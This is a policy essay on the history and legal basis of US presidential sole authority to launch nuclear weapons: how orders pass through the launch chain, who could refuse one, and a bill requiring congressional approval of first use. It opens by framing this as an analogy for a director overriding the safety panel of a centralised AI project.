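# Presidential sole launch authority and whether the leader of an AI project could overrule its safety authority

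## What sole launch authority is and how it arose

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. No other official has to agree first, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. Sole authority covers both retaliation and first use, which means using a nuclear weapon before an enemy has used one.

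In a project to build very powerful AI, some staff will have the job of judging whether the next model is safe. The project's leader might be able to overrule them, just as the president can overrule every adviser on the use of nuclear weapons.

Suppose a government merges its country's leading AI companies into one programme. This is a centralised AI project, a single national or international effort that replaces competing developers of the most advanced AI. The government that funds, authorises or commands the project is its political sponsor, and the manager who runs it is the director (in a private company, the chief executive). A panel of specialists serves as the safety authority, which decides whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. The engineers want to train a larger model, so they give the panel a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system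 is safe for a stated use. The panel finds the evidence too weak and refuses, but the director orders the training to start anyway, and it does. This is an override, an act by a leader that makes the project go ahead, or stop, against the safety authority's decision. A minister who forced the same result from outside the project would also be overriding the panel.

The director in the example made a decision to proceed, meaning a decision to start, resume or widen the training or use of a model. A rule of concurrence, under which an order has no effect until a second official agrees, would have blocked it. Authentication checks only that an order comes from the person entitled to give it, not whether the order is wise or lawful, so it would have let the director's order through. Even concurrence may provide little protection if the director also holds removal power, the legal power to dismiss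 an official, since he could then appoint a panel that agrees with him.

### Truman takes the decision away from the military

President Harry Truman did not have sole authority over the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 required the United States to get British consent before using the weapon against a third country, and Truman's role was mostly to decide not to interfere with plans already under way. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that the open-ended strike order of 25 July 1945 directed the air force to drop additional bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready.

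On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, told the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied by hand on the memo that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President", as transcribed in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023). Under the July order, the bombing would have continued until someone stopped it, but now it could not resume without Truman's approval.

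Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Japan's offer of surrender was probably also a more immediate reason. Knight-Boyle notes in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, that Japan had sent the offer in the early hours of that morning.

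Marshall's note covered dropping the bomb but not shipping it. He and Groves agreed orally to hold the material back until noon on 13 August. When the deadline came, Groves could reach neither Marshall nor the secretary of war, and neither he nor Marshall's deputy thought he had the authority to extend the delay. Groves still kept the material in the United States and sent word to Marshall that he was exceeding his instructions. By Groves's account, Marshall later told him how glad he was that Groves had held the material back.

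Congress gave the arrangement some legal support a year later, though less than people tend to assume. It had turned down an earlier bill, which the Army helped to draft, because that bill left too much power with the military. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead put the weapons in the hands of the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body whose five members the president appointed. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use he thought "necessary in the interest of national defense". Writers often cite this clause as the statutory basis of sole authority. But it concerns custody, that is, who physically holds the weapons, and contains nothing on who may order their use, as the commentary in President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. (President and the Bomb is the historian Alex Wellerstein's documentary website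 on nuclear command.)

At first, keeping nuclear weapons out of the military's custody was enough to keep the military from using them. The weapons had no locks yet, so anyone who held one could set it off. Truman's White House overstated the Act in November 1950, during the Korean War, when it announced that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb", though no statute provided for that.

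For three years after Hiroshima, no written policy settled who could order an atomic attack. When General Hoyt Vandenberg planned an atomic strike force in early 1946, he expected the targets to be set at a very high level, "probably by the President", according to President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, asked for a formal ruling, and he treated it as possible that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could order an attack on their own initiative. A State Department official, Edmund Gullion, could not see where the authority might lie other than with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs, according to President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*. So it was not obvious to these officials that the president should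 decide alone.

When his defence secretary, James Forrestal, raised the question of custody on 15 July 1948, Truman replied that he meant to keep the decision in his own hands. He would not have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop a bomb. On 21 July, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Forrestal brought the service secretaries to the White House and asked for custody of the whole stockpile. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting from the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Forrestal's side argued that split control invited confusion and failure to act in a surprise attack, and that soldiers must handle a weapon before they can use it well. The Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after its salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman answered that "this isn't a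 military weapon", since it was used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people. The Army secretary, Kenneth Royall, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he was refusing the request. He let the military hold no complete weapons until 1951, and never more than nine during the rest of his presidency.

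The formal rule followed on 16 September 1948, when the National Security Council, the president's committee for defence and foreign policy, adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. Paragraph 13 leaves the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required". This appears to be the first official statement of sole authority.

In NSC-30, the National Security Council argued that Soviet leaders should never have the slightest reason to think the United States would hold back, and it told the military to plan for atomic war. But it declined to settle in advance when the weapons might be used, saying that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". The president was therefore left to make the decision, with no test to satisfy first. John Hickerson of the State Department, who read the draft, thought this was dangerous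 because, without better planning and information, events might "force" a president into a rash choice at a few hours' notice.

### From restraint to speed

William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina have written that presidential control originally had nothing to do with using nuclear weapons quickly and "everything to do with never using them again". This seems right about Truman's own motives, but it slightly oversimplifies the debate in 1948, when speed was already an argument for loosening the president's control. Royall wanted a ruling so that there would be no delay after a sudden attack, and Forrestal wanted custody of the weapons for much the same reason. Within two decades, speed had become the main argument for letting the president decide alone.

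Knight-Boyle finds the first sign of the change in the Korean War. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb was under "active consideration", and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to seek a written promise of consultation. Truman would put on record only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Officials were now protecting the president's freedom to use the weapon. The State Department reasoned in a paper of April 1951 that his authority to order atomic attacks "should be in no way limited by commitments to others".

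Under Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, the physical basis of Truman's control disappeared. The stockpile had passed 18,000 weapons by January 1961, and the military had custody of about 90 per cent of them. The bomber force cut the time it needed to go to war from a planned 40 to 45 days in the late 1940s to two hours by 1957. The Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons, while the United States had almost no early warning and poor communications between the president and his forces. Under these conditions, letting only the president order the use of nuclear weapons was risky, because an enemy might kill him or cut him off before he gave the order.

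Eisenhower dealt with this by authorising certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies, a practice historians call predelegation. The national security policy of March 1956, which President and the Bomb reproduces, allowed for such authorisation and left the decision to the president. That April, Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Broader guidelines followed in May 1957, and in 1959 he approved detailed instructions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others. They could act if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him, and only until contact resumed.

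Eisenhower was uneasy about how far this delegation went. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he tightened the drafts himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He remarked that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to see the text. Still, the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If the Warsaw Pact had overrun those forces in West Germany with tanks and infantry, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

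The instructions did limit what commanders could do. McGeorge Bundy, Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the limits for Johnson in a 1964 memo that the National Security Archive obtained. Commanders could act without trying to consult the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. In other cases they had to make every effort to reach him first. If they could not reach him and the attack was on American forces overseas, they could strike the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

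In law this left sole authority intact. President and the Bomb defines sole authority to mean that all authority to use the weapons comes from the president and that nobody else has a formal veto. A commander following Eisenhower's instructions was using authority the president had delegated to him. In practice, however, a commander could end up making the decision himself. Bundy warned John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who met a large Russian military move and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative", but Kennedy left the instructions in place.

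In October 1968, Johnson cut back the standing orders, code-named Furtherance. Under the old orders, the death or disappearance of the president during an attack would have led to a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) shows, from the record of a White House meeting, that this held whichever country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or an accident. Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously urged him to change the orders. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. The new orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible and required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces.

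According to Knight-Boyle, later presidents withdrew the remaining delegations. The last formal one, to the head of North American air defence, seems to have ended in 1992, though until 1997 some submarine crews had the technical means to launch if they lost contact with the national command. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded US nuclear forces, told her that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications helped by making it less likely that commanders would have to act without word from Washington. The files remain largely secret, however, and in 2012 Burr said that the public record did not show whether any delegation survived.

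The modern defence of sole authority is based on how little time a president would have to respond to a missile attack. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that detecting the attack and passing on orders would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide, which is too little time to assemble a committee. This argument applies only to retaliation under attack, but sole authority also covers first use. In a slowly worsening crisis, a president considering first use might have days to consult and would still need nobody's agreement.

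### What the rule rests on

No statute names the president as the one person who may order a nuclear attack. The rule rests on practice since August 1945 and on policy documents that begin with NSC-30. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons 2025), a history of presidents' experience with the power, identifies the current document as a Defense Department instruction, *Controlling the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which the public cannot read. Lawyers also cite the clause of the Constitution that makes the president commander in chief, and the Congressional Research Service treats sole authority as inherent in that role. This argument may be correct as constitutional law, but it does not explain how the power arose. The argument came later, as *President and the Bomb* shows, and Truman acted out of fear of what the military would do with the bomb.

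In December 1962 Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason why the decision to use nuclear weapons should be the president's: "History had given him this power." Sole launch authority took shape through directives, so presidents have also been able to adjust it by directive, as Eisenhower and Johnson did in secret. No president has given it up, and in November 2024 the Defense Department reported to Congress that the latest guidance on nuclear employment, which Joe Biden had issued that year, "reaffirms that the President remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment".

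## How an order becomes a launch, and who could refuse it

A president who wants to use nuclear weapons has to tell a military command centre, where officers turn his decision into a coded message that crews in bunkers, submarines and aircraft will accept. Many people handle the order, and any of them could refuse to pass it on or carry it out. How much a refusal would achieve depends on the person's place in the chain of command and on what prompted the order. Knight-Boyle, following the political scientist Peter Feaver, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president because sensors have detected an attack from cases in which the president wakes the military.

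### When the military wakes the president

Most of the planning is done before any alarm. Each president issues written guidance on what the weapons should achieve, or keeps a predecessor's, and military planners turn it into targets and strike options. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president at all times in a briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense for a quick decision, so the book now holds a short list of options. The president can ask for something not on the list. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, can plan a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to plan a new strike with hundreds.

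Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later studied nuclear command at Princeton, described the remaining steps minute by minute in *Loose cannons* (2020). He assumed that Russia had fired land-based missiles and that the president wanted to retaliate before they landed.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
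| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call his advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and his options |
| 10 to 17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and the president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states his choice and proves his identity |
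| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order's codes, and land-based crews aim and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

Officers and advisers first hold an emergency conference to work out what is happening. Once the president wants to discuss a strike, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, opens a formal decision conference. A one-star officer holds that post, but on a normal shift the senior person in the room is a colonel. The president's advisers may not be on the line. Blair reported in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that notification often failed to reach them in time during exercises and real alerts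 over foreign missile launches. Sometimes none of them joined, and the president could talk only to the head of Strategic Command.

The advisers who do join have no vote. The defence secretary does not confirm the order, although many people believe he does. Officers in the war room listen to the discussion and start preparing a launch order as the president's choice becomes clear. When he announces it, an officer asks him for a code from the "biscuit", a plastic card that he or his aide carries. This code only identifies him. The military holds the codes that unlock the weapons and authorise their launch. The officers put those codes, the strike plan and the launch time into a message of about 150 characters and send it directly to the crews.

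Published estimates of these timings differ slightly. The usual estimate is that the president has under ten minutes to decide, but Blair puts it at roughly six, the figure Ronald Reagan also used. Sending the order takes about one minute according to Knight-Boyle and up to two according to Blair. Crews can fire land-based missiles two minutes after they receive the order. Submarine crews need about 15 minutes, or 12 according to Lewis in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

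In this first kind of case, the officers who assess the warning may have the best chance of preventing a mistaken launch. If they report no confidence in an alarm, the president may never hear of it. They are supposed to reach a first judgement within three minutes. In the two most frightening false alarms of the Cold War, Blair writes, American warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert, and their superiors fired them on the spot for the delay. On the Soviet side, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov broke protocol in September 1983 by deciding that a computer report of incoming American missiles was a glitch. But warning officers judge only whether an attack is real, and a president who wants to strike first does not need a warning from them.

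### What the codes and the second officer check

The military's two-person rule forbids any one person to have access to or control over a nuclear weapon. Blair notes that the president is the one exception. The rule protects against a rogue officer or a thief, and together with the locks on the weapons it makes a launch without a valid order very unlikely. It does not give a second person the job of deciding whether a valid order is a good one.

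Authentication happens twice, first when the war room checks the president's code and again when each crew opens a safe and compares the codes in the message with its own sealed set. If they match, the crew assumes the order came from the president, but the match shows only that the message came from a command post that holds the codes. Blair wrote that launch officers like himself could not have told a presidential order from one sent by someone else with access to the codes. He also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

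A refusal at the bottom of the chain of command might do little to stop a launch of land-based missiles. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews, each of two officers in an underground capsule. Both officers must turn their keys at the same moment to cast their crew's single vote, and two votes are enough to launch. If all six officers in three of the crews refused, the other two crews could still launch the missiles by turning their keys.

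To stop the launch, officers in at least four of the five crews would have to refuse. Four officers would be enough if each sat in a different capsule, because one officer who leaves a key unturned cancels the crew's vote. But if every officer independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, at least two crews would still vote to launch about 99.4 per cent of the time. At three in ten, it would be about 80 per cent. The design allows a squadron that has lost three crews in an attack to fire, and it also allows the squadron to fire if three crews refuse.

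The Air Force also prepares crews not to refuse. In Blair's day, launch officers signed documents saying they were willing to fire without reservation, and they carried out hundreds of mock launches. He and his crewmate practised until they could launch scores of missiles by reflex, within one or two minutes of receiving the order.

Submarine crews have more opportunity to refuse. A launch reportedly requires the captain, navigation officer, missile officer and launch control officer, so any one of them might be able to stop that boat from firing. According to Blair, submarines that received an order without any earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm that it was valid. This would delay the launch, but the crew would again be checking only whether the order was genuine.

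### When the president wakes the military

If the president calls the war room unprompted, with no missiles in the air, the formal steps are the same but there is no deadline. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the officers on duty would probably use the time to question the president and bring senior advisers onto the line. He would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was waking him about nuclear weapons. Then he would have looked for what he called an "entering argument", a crisis or conflict that explained why they were discussing nuclear use. Without one, in Kehler's view, whoever received the order should tell the president that they needed more information, which is different from telling him no.

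Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear strategy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told her more bluntly, "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it." Feaver had made a similar point to the Senate in 2017, saying that the president would need many people to cooperate and that their questions would slow the process down.

Blair accepted that the timeline could stretch in such a case, but stressed that the president could end the discussion at any moment and order the strike. If the president picked an option from the black book, the forces could carry it out in minutes. The safeguard therefore depends on whether officers would delay an authenticated order while they waited for answers, and no rule of concurrence entitles them to do so. Kehler could not imagine them replying "You got it, boss" to an illegal order, though he granted it was theoretically possible.

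His account is fairly convincing for a president who calls when there is no crisis and has no reason to give. It is less reassuring for the cases he thinks most likely, where the United States is already in a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary or in a regional war that has gone badly. In those cases the entering argument exists, and in Kehler's words "we have ways to make that happen for the president", so questions would delay a reckless order much less than they would delay a baseless one.

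### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order is punishable by up to five years' confinement in peacetime and by death in war, so an officer who refuses an order as unlawful risks severe punishment if that judgement is wrong. A nuclear strike would have to meet three main tests under the law of armed conflict. Military necessity must justify it, the attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, and the harm to civilians must not be out of proportion to the military gain.

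Few people in the chain could apply these tests. Missile crews do not know why the president gave the order, or even whether an attack on the United States is under way. Feaver told the senators that crews presume an order is legal if it comes down the chain of command from a competent authority. In practice, the duty therefore falls on the war room's senior officers and the head of Strategic Command. Lawyers would almost certainly advise them, but the officers are not lawyers, and no court would rule until after they had decided. If the president chose an option from the black book, military lawyers would already have approved it for some circumstances.

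The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to order a nuclear strike on 14 November 2017 (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017). It was the first congressional committee hearing on the subject since 1976. Donald Trump had been making threats against North Korea, and Senator Chris Murphy said he feared that a president "so unstable" might order a strike "wildly out of step with U.S. national security interests" (Lincoln Daily News, *Senate committee questions Trump's nuclear authority*, 2017). The chairman, Bob Corker, denied that the hearing was aimed at Trump.

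The witnesses were Kehler, Feaver and Brian McKeon, a lawyer who had been acting under secretary of defence for policy under Barack Obama. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*, all three argued that the system already contained layers of safeguards and review, and urged Congress to be careful about changing it. When a senator asked McKeon whether any policy could limit the president's authority without weakening deterrence, he answered that "hard cases make bad law". Kehler said the military follows orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". Senator Ed Markey was not persuaded, and said he did not think the country "should be trusting the generals to be a check on the President".

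Blair found the generals' assurances weak too, partly because of how the order travels. The war room normally sends it directly to the crews and Strategic Command at the same time. Strategic Command's commander could try to send a termination order, but it would almost certainly arrive too late. He could withhold the launch order only if Strategic Command had taken over the war room's duties. Blair also pointed out that a duty to refuse illegal orders wouldn't stop officers from carrying out a legal order that was a terrible idea. The generals hadn't indicated which orders they would consider illegal. They seemed ready to defer to the president on whether a threat was imminent, and that judgment could turn an unprovoked attack into lawful self-defence.

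The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultations and changes in the order more often than to outright refusal. This would still reduce the damage if the president dropped a target or waited a day, but it depends on his willingness to listen.

If the president is not willing to accept a refusal, he can use his removal power. At the hearing, Kehler was asked what would happen after a commander said he was not ready to proceed, and he replied that he did not exactly know. McKeon said the president could have the defence secretary order the commander to act and, if the commander still resisted, replace either the secretary or the commander. There might be no time for this under missile attack, but in a slow crisis there would be plenty of time both for officers to question an order and for the president to find others who would not.

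### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It held that launch officers did not need to know this, and it discharged him in 1975.

Hering had not refused any order. He had asked for evidence about the president's judgement, which authentication cannot provide. If he had finished his training and later refused to turn his key, he would have stopped one of five crews from voting to launch. In a court martial, he would have had to show that the order was unlawful, though he would have known almost nothing about it when he refused.

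James Schlesinger was much closer to the president. As Richard Nixon's defence secretary, he grew so worried about Nixon's behavior that he told military officials to come to him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. Knight-Boyle dates the instruction to 1974, the year Nixon resigned, but Blair places it before the nuclear alert of October 1973.

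Schlesinger had no legal power to block a launch, because the defence secretary's agreement was not required. Officers who ignored his instruction and transmitted Nixon's order would have been following the proper procedure. If they had chosen to call him first, Schlesinger could have gained some time to argue with Nixon. A 1986 law placed the defence secretary between the president and the military commanders, but it lets the president direct otherwise.

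The October 1973 alert shows that officials who work around a president do not always act with more restraint. Kissinger, Schlesinger and two senior military officers put American forces on their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis because they feared that Soviet troops would join the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Blair was on duty in a Montana launch capsule that night and received a message to prepare to fire. Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence", as Blair puts it, and knew nothing about the alert.

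In the last months of Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took steps much like Schlesinger's. He called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. According to reporting by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, summarised in Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons*, he also summoned senior officers from the war room to review the launch procedures and asked them to call him if a nuclear order came. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, he reportedly told Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, that "we're not going to allow anything crazy, illegal, immoral or unethical to happen".

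Milley could not legally have kept all of that promise. In a September 2021 memorandum to Congress, he said he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the memorandum, his role was to join the decision conference, help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". The officers below him would have had grounds to refuse an illegal order but not one that was merely crazy or immoral, and they had no duty to wait for his opinion of such an order.

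If called, Schlesinger or Milley could also have alerted the vice president, who can take over a president's powers under the 25th Amendment if a majority of the cabinet agrees in writing that the president is unable to do his job. This is a lawful way to stop a president, but Blair thought it might well be too slow, given how few steps separate an order from a launch. He called Schlesinger's intervention possibly prudent, though unreliable and a bad precedent.

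### An erratic president in a war

Weaver was confident that the system would stop a baseless order in peacetime, but he conceded to Knight-Boyle that it offers little protection against a president who is "erratic in a war". In wartime the president has wide authority as commander in chief to decide how to use the armed forces, and it is much easier to make a legal case for a strike. Weaver gave the example of an option that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans. He said it would count as proportionate, provided that someone could show the lawyers it would really have that effect.

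That proviso may not provide much protection. Any such demonstration rests on a forecast of what the enemy will do next, made during a nuclear crisis and possibly within minutes. The president's own advisers may also be pushing towards a launch. General Lee Butler, who once headed the strategic forces, said that military planners had built a process to drive the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officers call this "jamming" the president, and people who stand in for him in exercises still complain of it.

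To study how people behave in that position, Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, in which the participant is the president. The journalist Julian Borger described his turn in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021). A siren sounds in the Oval Office and an officer leads the president to an underground room, while the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. Sensors have detected 299 Russian missiles, probably heading for the American missile silos, and the expected death toll is 2 million. A general warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles if the president does not decide before the countdown ends.

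The aide then puts three options on the desk. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the largest 30 to 45 million. Doing nothing is possible but isn't listed. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the alarm and learned that nobody could be sure. He rejected all three options and ordered that a strike go ahead only if the first missiles landed, proving the attack was real.

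Most participants in a study of decision making in a nuclear crisis chose to launch. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security states that the researchers gathered their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner 2024) describes one experiment and two controlled observations. Kütt told Borger at the time that the great majority had picked one of the three response options and very few had decided not to respond. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's later interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds launched, even though participants had heard that the alarm might be false. Weiner suspected that some chose an option just to get the ordeal over with.

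Students and policy staff in headsets are imperfect stand-ins for a president, and they knew that nobody would die. A real president might be more cautious, but not necessarily better prepared. The researchers found no evidence that any president except Carter had ever taken part in a realistic drill. A general who stood beside him in one exercise told Blair that Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack, which would have almost guaranteed that the Soviet Union fired everything it had left.

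Weiner then tested whether the printed menu itself affects the decision. In a survey experiment, more people declined to launch when the menu included an explicit option not to, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Those who switched would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. It seems they wanted to hold back but didn't think to ask.

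Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, found a related effect with three colleagues when they asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save American troops. Some people who preferred not to strike when offered only one kind of strike changed their minds when a second, deadlier one was added. A bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians looked better beside one that would kill two million. Shops use the same effect to sell large popcorn. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues more broadly that biases familiar from consumer research may also distort leaders' nuclear decisions.

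These surveys questioned ordinary citizens under no time pressure, so the size of the effect on a president is unknown. If it affects presidents at all, the officers who write the black book have more influence over a launch than the officers who could refuse one, and they exercise it years in advance and largely out of sight. Blair reports that during the Cold War military planners denied access to senior civilians who wanted to check whether the options matched the president's guidance. If a president had ordered a large strike that was supposed to avoid Soviet cities, it would have destroyed all the major ones.

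Weiner wants every briefing to include the option not to launch, with the same visual and audio support as the other options. The president could add it through his own written guidance, without a change in the law, and he would remain free to ignore it.

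## Requiring Congress to approve a first strike

A president would find a statute harder to ignore than his own written guidance. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, have proposed one that would require a vote of Congress before first use of nuclear weapons but leave the president free to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Earlier versions of the bill date from September 2016, when Barack Obama was president, and January 2017, four days after Donald Trump took office. The current version is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (S. 192), which has six Senate co-sponsors besides Markey, all Democrats except the independent Bernie Sanders. Lieu introduced the companion House bill, H.R. 669, a day after the Senate bill.

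Neither bill has advanced far. S. 192 went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and PolicySoup's tracker still listed H.R. 669, the House bill, as in committee in July 2026. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Markey also drafted the same limit as an amendment to the annual defence bill, under the heading *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025).

In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 61 per cent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, though they may not want Congress to decide instead.

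### What the bill forbids

The bill would ban federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and the declaration expressly authorised such a strike. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. Its looser authorisations to use force, such as the one passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, would not count. The 1941 declaration of war against Japan did not mention atomic weapons, so under this rule Truman would have needed a second vote in Congress before bombing Hiroshima, and asking for one would have revealed the bomb's existence.

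Retaliation is exempt only if, before the president orders it, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have both confirmed to him that someone has used nuclear weapons against the United States, one of its territories or an ally. In the 2017 version, the president could determine this himself. The new wording stops him from inventing an attack, but it also means that retaliation for a real attack would count as first use if he ordered it before hearing from both officials. Blair reported that in past exercises and alerts, the president's advisers often failed to join the call in time.

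The bill requires that there "has been a nuclear strike", and it is unclear whether missiles still in flight count as one. If they don't, the bill would forbid the president to launch before the first warhead lands, the situation that defenders of sole authority cite most often. Senator William Fulbright avoided this problem in 1972 by proposing a similar limit with exceptions for both an attack and "an irrevocable launch of nuclear weapons".

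The bill has other gaps, all of which Congress could fix with a few words. A nuclear attack on an American aircraft carrier on the high seas would not clearly trigger the exception, because the bill doesn't mention the armed forces. And once the two officials had confirmed a strike, the president could apparently use nuclear weapons against any enemy, since the current text no longer requires that the target be the country that attacked.

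The bill would not change the codes or the launch procedure, so the war room could still send an unlawful order and the crews could still carry it out. Its main practical effect would probably be to make it easier for senior officers to judge whether they had a duty to refuse. They would only need to know whether Congress had declared war and whether anyone had confirmed a nuclear attack, rather than weigh necessity and proportionality. Missile crews would still have to rely on the officers above them.

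### Whether Congress has the power to pass it

*Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a legal memorandum from the Congressional Research Service, set out the constitutional arguments about the 2017 version of the bill. Both sides usually begin with Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in the case where the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will, in which case he can prevail only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. The dispute over the bill is therefore about whether the choice to use a nuclear weapon is one of those exclusive powers.

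Opponents say the bill is unconstitutional because the president is commander in chief and Congress may not make battlefield decisions for him. The legal scholar Robert Turner compared a ban on using a particular weapon to a law that orders a unit from one hill to another during a battle. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers went further and concluded that decisions about how to respond to a terrorist threat, and with how much force, were "for the President alone to make", although many scholars reject that opinion. Opponents can also cite a Civil War case in which the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports on the grounds that a president must "resist force by force" without waiting for Congress. But Congress had not forbidden the blockade, whereas this bill would forbid a first strike without congressional approval.

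Supporters point to the military powers that the Constitution gives Congress. It can declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, make rules for the armed forces and decide what to pay for. If Congress can refuse to build a weapon, they argue, it must also have the lesser power to build it on conditions. When the Senate debated Fulbright's amendment, Senator Jacob Javits accepted that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but suspected that once the weapon was there, its use might be a matter for the commander in chief. The Senate rejected the amendment by 68 votes to 10, but much of the debate was about other things, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about the constitutional question.

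Some of the best precedents for Congress come from an undeclared naval war with France around 1800. In *Little v. Barreme*, the navy had seized a Danish ship that it suspected of being American and trading with France. The Supreme Court held that the seizure went beyond what Congress had authorised, even though the president might have had the power to order it if there had been no statute. Supporters conclude that Congress can limit how a president fights. But the statutes in those cases limited which ships the navy could seize, not which weapons it could use, so they don't settle the matter.

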